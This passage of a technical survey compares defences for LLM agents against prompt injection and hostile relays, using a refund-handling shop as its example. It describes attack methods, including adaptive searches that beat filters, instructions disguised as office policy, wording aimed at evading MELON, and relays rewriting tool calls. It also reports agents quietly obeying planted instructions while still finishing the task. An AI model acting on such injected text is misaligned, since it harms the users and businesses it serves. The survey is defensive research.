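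To sign its responses, a provider would need only one pair of keys, a signature in the header of each response, and a public page with the key. It could start without waiting for other providers. But customers who connect directly gain little from a signature, and those who use cut-price resellers may be breaking the provider's rules, so the provider has little reason to serve them. The strongest reason to sign is that companies using legitimate gateways would pay for the assurance. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* addresses this lack of incentive by proposing protections introduced in stages, each of which should benefit its adopters immediately.

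### Relays sealed in attested hardware

If providers won't sign, a relay can use attestation to prove which program it is running. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory even the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor hashes the program in the enclave and signs a statement containing the hash. Someone on another computer can then check the statement to learn exactly which program is running.

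In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this to build a relay called AEGIS. The part that handles the text runs in an enclave and passes the text on unchanged, while ordinary software outside manages accounts and billing. A small program on the shop's side checks the attestation and sends nothing until the hash matches the published code. The encrypted connection then ends inside the enclave, where the operator can't reach it. The operator can't divert the text to another relay either, because the provider addresses are part of the enclave's code and changing them would change the hash. In tests, AEGIS blocked every kind of attack that Liu and colleagues had described and added about six milliseconds per request.

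| | Signed responses (sign-c) | Attested relay (AEGIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it | The provider and the user | The relay's operator and the user |
| Relay changes a tool call | The user's software rejects it | The operator can't reach it |
| Relay changes the readable text | Not covered | The operator can't reach it |
| Relay copies secrets | Only the optional encryption prevents it | The operator can't read them |
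| Relay converts between formats | Possible in principle, untested | Not possible, because the text must pass unchanged |
| Customer's hidden instruction misleads the model | No help | No help |

AEGIS needs nothing from the provider, so it is easier to introduce, and it protects secrets as well as tool calls. But it requires more trust from the shop, which has to rely on the processor's maker. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the chip and attacks that infer secrets from its behaviour. The operator can still see the length and timing of each message. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it can be trusted, so somebody has to read the code. The part that handles the text has only 851 lines, and when the researchers planted ten faults in it, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

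A dishonest operator has no reason to install AEGIS, but customers could refuse to use relays without it. A simpler option for the shop is to connect directly to the provider. Because it uses one model for one narrow job, it would lose little more than the ability to switch models quickly.

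## Defences that work across channels

Most general defences take one of three approaches. Some rely on the model itself to detect an attack, with help from training, warnings or markers around outside text. Others use a second model, such as a guard or a cleaning filter, to detect it. A third group uses ordinary software to limit what outside text can cause, even if no model detects the attack.

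### Warnings, markers and guards in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (October 2026) tested several of these defences on agents that run shell commands. The researchers wrote 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, deploying software and organising files, and 56 scenarios in which an attacker tries to steal data, change it without permission, gain extra privileges, weaken the system's safeguards or install hostile packages. Each agent worked in an isolated container and found the hostile instruction in a place it would normally read, such as a settings file, a file name or a program's output.

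The researchers ran 26,220 attacks on 19 undefended models, and GPT-4o mini judged the results. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. A separate check for physical traces, such as a changed password file, found a success rate of 15.4%. The models' rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the lowest figure is misleading because a spending limit cut Claude's runs short. The average may also be too low, because GPT-4o mini missed 24 of 60 successful attacks in a sample that people also labelled, though that sample contained unusually many hard cases.

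Models openly refused in at most 1% of runs. GPT-5 obeyed 26.3% of the attacks and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, often because it treated the planted instruction as a normal step in the job. A user who checked only that the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

To compare defences, the researchers chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and ran them on five models.

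| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Warning to follow only the user's task, repeated after everything the agent reads | 14.3% |
| Markers that label each text's source | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The warning worked best, but its effect on task completion varied. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's completion rate by 42.4 percentage points, probably because the model worked on the user's task instead of the attacker's, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9 points. Markers lowered the rate by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 for GPT-4o mini. The two guards are general safety classifiers for conversations, and an instruction to change a build script doesn't look like a harmful conversation. The comparison is slightly uneven because, on four of the five models, the researchers tested the warning, the markers and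 paraphrasing on only seven of the ten tasks.

These rates also depend on the software around the model. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 102 worked again. The warning may not help translators, since Qin and colleagues found that a similar one made no difference to translation.

Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in data, cut the success rate of attacks from 29.6% to 7.8% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Shi and colleagues also trained Gemini on attacks, without noticeably weakening its other abilities, but they don't consider training sufficient on its own.

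### Attackers who adapt to the defence

INFUSE's attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt after a failure. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attackers had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

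Like TAP in the Gemini tests, the study's main automated method uses an LLM to revise attack texts according to how well they work on the defended system. This adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences, putting markers around outside text and repeating the user's request after it, where fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Filters from ProtectAI, Meta and Google each let more than 90% of the adaptive attacks through, and a fourth filter, PIGuard, let through 71%.

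Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office rules. In one, company policy required staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a specific tracking file. A filter that blocked such sentences would also block many legitimate ones.

Keeping the defence secret helped only a little. A system called MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool calls again, the outside text must have caused them. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew and used texts that told the model to ignore the hostile part if it was only writing a summary.

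Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for attacks on filters, the filter's own confidence scores, neither of which an ordinary customer has. The results show that these defences can be broken, but the researchers still regard filters as useful against careless attackers. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a contest. Together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

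Newer models are much harder for people to break. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that attacks collected in Gray Swan's contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They therefore built a stronger attacker out of 16 cooperating agents. The agents work in pairs that start with different strategies, and all of them share notes and a ranking of the best attempts.

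The attacks in this test asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user books a tutor. A model can't resist these just by recognising harmful requests. This makes the test relevant to the shop, where a fraudulent refund looks like a legitimate one.

With up to 320 attempts per scenario, the agents broke 34 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the test. They broke 90 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99 each on Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacking model mattered too. In the first 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon broke 13 scenarios when attacking itself, while three weaker Gemini models broke none. Attacks may therefore improve along with the models they target.

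The attackers received partial credit for near misses, which a real target wouldn't give them, and Google had switched off the protections outside its models. Even so, Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the model alone.

Software outside the model can block attacks that the model fails to resist. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only one it didn't break was application code that checked each answer before delivering it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily search an answer for a known secret, but it can't catch a wrong refund this way because there is no telltale string to search for. To stop a wrong refund, the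 software needs a record of where the refund's details came from.

### How CaMeL follows data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps track of this. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, which works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the actions to take. It doesn't read any outside text, so a hostile document can't rewrite the plan.
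2. A quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts the values the program needs, such as an order number. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy and stops the call if they don't match.

The division between two models wouldn't be enough without the labels. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email. The plan is sound, but an attacker who controls the email can still supply the account number. With labels, the interpreter can trace the number to the email and block the payment.

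CaMeL assumes that whoever gives the task is trustworthy. A shop can't assume this about its customers, because the person asking for a refund may be an attacker. The shop should therefore write the refund plan itself, in advance, and use the customer's message only to fill in values.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with five other defences against an adaptive attacker that sees only how often an attack works and has six rounds to improve it. PIGuard is a filter, and DataFilter removes suspected instructions from text. The other four defences limit the agent's actions. Progent checks each call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, DRIFT restricts the agent to a planned series of calls, and CaMeL and ROPE trace where each argument came from.

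| Defence | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed without attack | GPT-4o mini: fixed attack | GPT-4o mini: adaptive attack | GPT-5.4 mini: tasks completed without attack | GPT-5.4 mini: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Reminder of the user's task | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
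| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

On the weaker model, the defences that limit actions are clearly safer than the rest. CaMeL stops every attack there, but it also blocks more than half of the useful work. On GPT-5.4 mini, a simple reminder seems almost as safe as CaMeL and allows far more work, so anyone choosing a defence from the last two columns alone would pick the reminder.

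That would be a mistake if the shop expects determined attackers. Six rounds is a short search, and the longer one by Nasr and colleagues defeated a very similar reminder more than 95% of the time. Better wording doesn't help an attacker in the same way against CaMeL, because its interpreter checks where a value came from, not how persuasive the text was. In the banking tasks, the closest to refunds, no attack on CaMeL succeeded with any of the five models tested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small preliminary test in which an adaptive attack on Progent did no better than a fixed one (2.6% against 4.2%).

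An attack's chance of success also depends on how much the user's request specifies. With PIGuard protecting a GPT-4o mini agent, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request named the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when it left the action itself to outside text. For example, if the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, an attack can look like one more item. The shop can avoid this weakness by never letting a message or document decide what kind of action the agent takes.

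### The integrity rule

Data-flow control rests on a rule like the one in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*: an output is no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy of its inputs and the component that made it. If I stands for a level of trust, or integrity, then

I(output) = min(I(component), I(input 1), …, I(input *n*))

Suppose the shop gives level 2 to its own rules and records, level 1 to companies it has contracts with, and level 0 to everyone else.

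| Output | Component | Least trusted input | Level of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| English translation of a complaint | Translation company (1) | Customer's message (0) | 0 |
| Turkish translation of the shop's reply | Translation company (1) | Shop's reply (2) | 1 |
| Delivery date | Order plugin (1) | Courier's record (1) | 1 |
| Refund rule | Shop's restricted store (2) | Rule approved by the shop (2) | 2 |
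| Refund plan that arrives through an unknown reseller's relay | Relay (0) | Shop's instructions (2) | 0 |

A stranger's message is still a stranger's text after it has been translated, summarised or stored in the knowledge base. The shop can get a more trustworthy value only by looking it up in a more trustworthy source. For example, it can use the customer's order number to find an order on that customer's account, then take the price from its own record.

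### Which refunds the rule blocks

Suppose the shop's policy requires level 1 or higher for the reason, the amount and the destination of a refund.

| Proposed action | Deciding value and its level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a lost parcel to the card that paid for it | Courier's and order records (1) | Allowed |
| Send the refund to an account named in the message | Message (0) | Blocked |
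| Pay €400 for a €40 order because the message asks for it | Message (0) | Blocked |
| Pay because the translation mentions a manager's approval | Translation (0) | Blocked |
| Skip the return because a forum post says so | Forum post (0) | Blocked |
| Look up the order number in the message | Message (0) | Allowed if the order is on the customer's account |

The software would block the approval note without having to determine whether the customer wrote it, the translator followed an instruction to add it, or someone at the translation company typed it in.

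Some harm is still possible because the shop's records can't show how many cups in a parcel were broken, so it may accept customers' word for small claims. Suppose a customer writes that one of three cups broke, and a compromised translator changes this to all three. The software labels the claim as only level 0, but the policy permits small claims at that level, so the shop pays for three cups. A false but plausible translation carries the same label as an accurate one. The shop could limit such refunds, or compare a second translation when the amount is large.

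The translator can also harm an honest customer. If it turns "my parcel never arrived" into "my parcel arrived", the agent may do nothing, so a check on refund calls would never run.

Outside text can influence which of several permitted actions an agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this branch steering. The system prevents an attacker from adding a step to the plan, but the attacker may still choose between a refund and a replacement if the plan allows both.

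### Gaps in the tracking

The guarantee also depends on complete labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets "needs review" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the customer's message mentions damage. If the message doesn't, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the message determined it. An attacker could therefore avoid a review by not mentioning damage. Information can also leak when CaMeL retries a failed plan, because the failure reveals something about the data.

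Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they have to find buttons on pages that an attacker may control. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a fake cookie banner could still mislead a CaMeL-based agent, even when additional models checked the screen.

INFUSE tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent for shell commands, and neither measurably reduced attacks on any of the five models. With Progent, the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and three of the four models with results for useful work did 64 to 75% less of it. One likely reason is that a shell command can do almost anything, so rules loose enough for ordinary work also allow attacks. A refund tool with separate fields for the order, amount and destination is much easier to control.

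### The objection that strict tracking blocks useful work

Under the integrity rule, trust can fall but never rises by itself. If one customer's delivery note lowers the label of a whole tool result, everything the agent writes afterwards may inherit that label, until the agent can hardly do anything. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this label creep. In its simulations, the size of a system and the way it distributed tools among agents strongly affected how far labels spread. Better design reduced the loss but couldn't prevent it.

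Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *PISanitizer* that policies are hard to write correctly and don't suit tasks such as summarising or answering questions. A model that only summarises a document may make no tool call for a policy to check. They instead propose a filter that tells a model to follow any instruction in a document, then deletes the words that attract the model's attention. More compelling instructions are therefore easier to find. In their tests, the attack success rate was close to zero, but this filter, too, would leave false statements in place.

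One reply to the objection is to track labels more precisely. If a tool result labels each field separately, a hostile delivery note doesn't contaminate the delivery date beside it. *Sightline* (2026) goes further and estimates which inputs influenced a call, so that the call inherits only their labels. In its tests on AgentDojo, it let no attack call through and removed more label creep than seven other methods, though its lead over the next-best method, which removed 38.3%, was not statistically significant. Because it estimates influence, it gives up some of the certainty of strict tracking.

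Unlike CaMeL, whose quarantined model can't use tools at all, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model call tools after it reads outside text, if the policy permits calls with such a low label.

Another reply is to intervene only when outside text seems to be driving a risky action. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure this by removing one piece of text at a time. The influence of a text X on an action Y is

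Δ = log P(Y with all the text) − log P(Y without X)

Suppose an agent has a 0.8 probability of sending money to a new account. The probability would be 0.6 without the user's request and 0.01 without a delivery note. Measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities with and without each text, the request's influence is 0.29 and the note's is 4.38. The note is clearly the main cause of the action, so the system cleans it, deletes the agent's reasoning based on it and asks the agent to decide again. Kim and colleagues report near-zero attack success with little loss of speed or useful work. The method would need to be used carefully in the shop, where an honest customer's message should also have a large influence on a refund.

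The cost in time and money is moderate in some systems and severe in others.

| System | Measured cost compared with weaker or no protection |
|---|---|
| Flowsh, for shell commands | 25 to 34% more time and 24 to 55% more tokens |
| SPIDES, for web browsers | $0.37 to $1.42 per task, up from $0.17 to $0.66 |
| CaMeL adapted for computer use | 1.88 times the tokens |
| FIDES, a similar system, adapted for computer use | 29.6 times the tokens |

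The first two rows come from *Flowsh* (2026) and *SPIDES* (2026), and the others from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. FIDES has much higher overhead because it resends the whole history to the planning model at every step, while CaMeL plans once. The shop's refund plan hardly changes from one customer to the next, so the shop could write it once and avoid most of this overhead. It would also lose less useful work than AutoDojo's averages suggest, because those averages cover agents that must handle many different requests.

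### Least privilege

A simpler way to limit damage is to follow the principle of least privilege and give the agent only the rights its job needs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a list of permitted tools isn't enough. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The attacker wants to redirect another regular payment to a different account. Both changes use the same tool, so a defence has to check the arguments as well as the tool's name.

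Attack tests can also hide excess privilege. If the model ignores an attack, nobody finds out whether the defence would have stopped it. Sharma and colleagues therefore offer the defence calls that the task doesn't need and measure how many it would allow, weighted by harm:

leakage = total weight of the unnecessary calls allowed ÷ total weight of the unnecessary calls offered

A harmless lookup has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment to someone else has a weight of 27. Suppose a defence faces three lookups and one such payment. Allowing only the three lookups gives a leakage of 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, while allowing only the payment gives 27 ÷ 30, or 90%.

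One paper tested five defences, including CaMeL, Progent and Claude Code's automatic approval mode. Two of them had almost the same leakage, but the slightly stricter one completed 37 percentage points more of the harmless tasks. Tight limits therefore don't have to reduce useful work, and a lot depends on how well they fit the task.

The shop could give its refund tool a single input, the order number. The payment system would check that the order belongs to the customer and qualifies for a refund, then pay the recorded amount to the original card. Even an attacker with full control of the model couldn't redirect the money, because the tool has no field for another account. This would also limit the damage from a hostile relay, as long as the payment system identifies the customer from the shop's own login and not from the tool call.

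### Asking a person to confirm

Strict policies will sometimes block honest requests, so the software needs a way to ask a person for approval. If a policy blocks a refund at a shop, for example, the software has to ask an employee, because the customer would approve their own refund.

People make worse approval decisions when software asks too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A company shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that an action is safe to automate.

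Limiting what an agent can do reduces how often it has to ask for approval. Anthropic found that running commands in a restricted environment cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The shop could similarly pay refunds automatically when its records support them and send only the doubtful ones to an employee.

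The employee also needs to see more than the action itself, which, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, may not contain the information needed to judge it. "Refund €40 to the original card" looks harmless, but the customer might be making a sixth claim for broken cups this month. The screen should show earlier claims, the delivery record and the original Turkish message, because an employee who sees only a mistranslation could approve the wrong refund in good faith.

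### Attackers and defences compared

The table compares the defences by what the attacker controls. Its last column adds measures specific to each channel.

| Attacker's position | Training, warnings and markers | Guards and filters | Data-flow control and least privilege | Confirmation by an employee | Specific measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who hides an instruction in a message | Stop many attacks, fewer if the attacker adapts | Stop careless attacks | Block refunds that depend on the message | Helps if the employee sees the original | Filters before and after translation |
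| Translator that changes a customer's claim | No help | No help with a plausible claim | Block it only where records can settle the matter | Helps only with independent evidence | Comparison with the original |
| Author of a false document in the knowledge base | Help against instructions, not false facts | Help against instructions, not false facts | Block refunds based on the document | Helps if the employee sees the source | Control over who can write |
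| Plugin author who writes a hostile tool description | Help, especially in some newer models | Catch crude wording | Limit other tools, but the planning model may read the description | Helps if the employee sees every input | Separate agents for separate jobs |
| Plugin owner who adds hostile code | No help | No help if they read only text | Limit the data the plugin receives | No help, because the code runs afterwards | Pinning with a hash check |
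| Relay operator who rewrites tool calls | No help | Help only if the guard doesn't use the same relay | The payment system's own limits still hold | Helps if the request doesn't pass through the relay | Signed responses or a direct connection |
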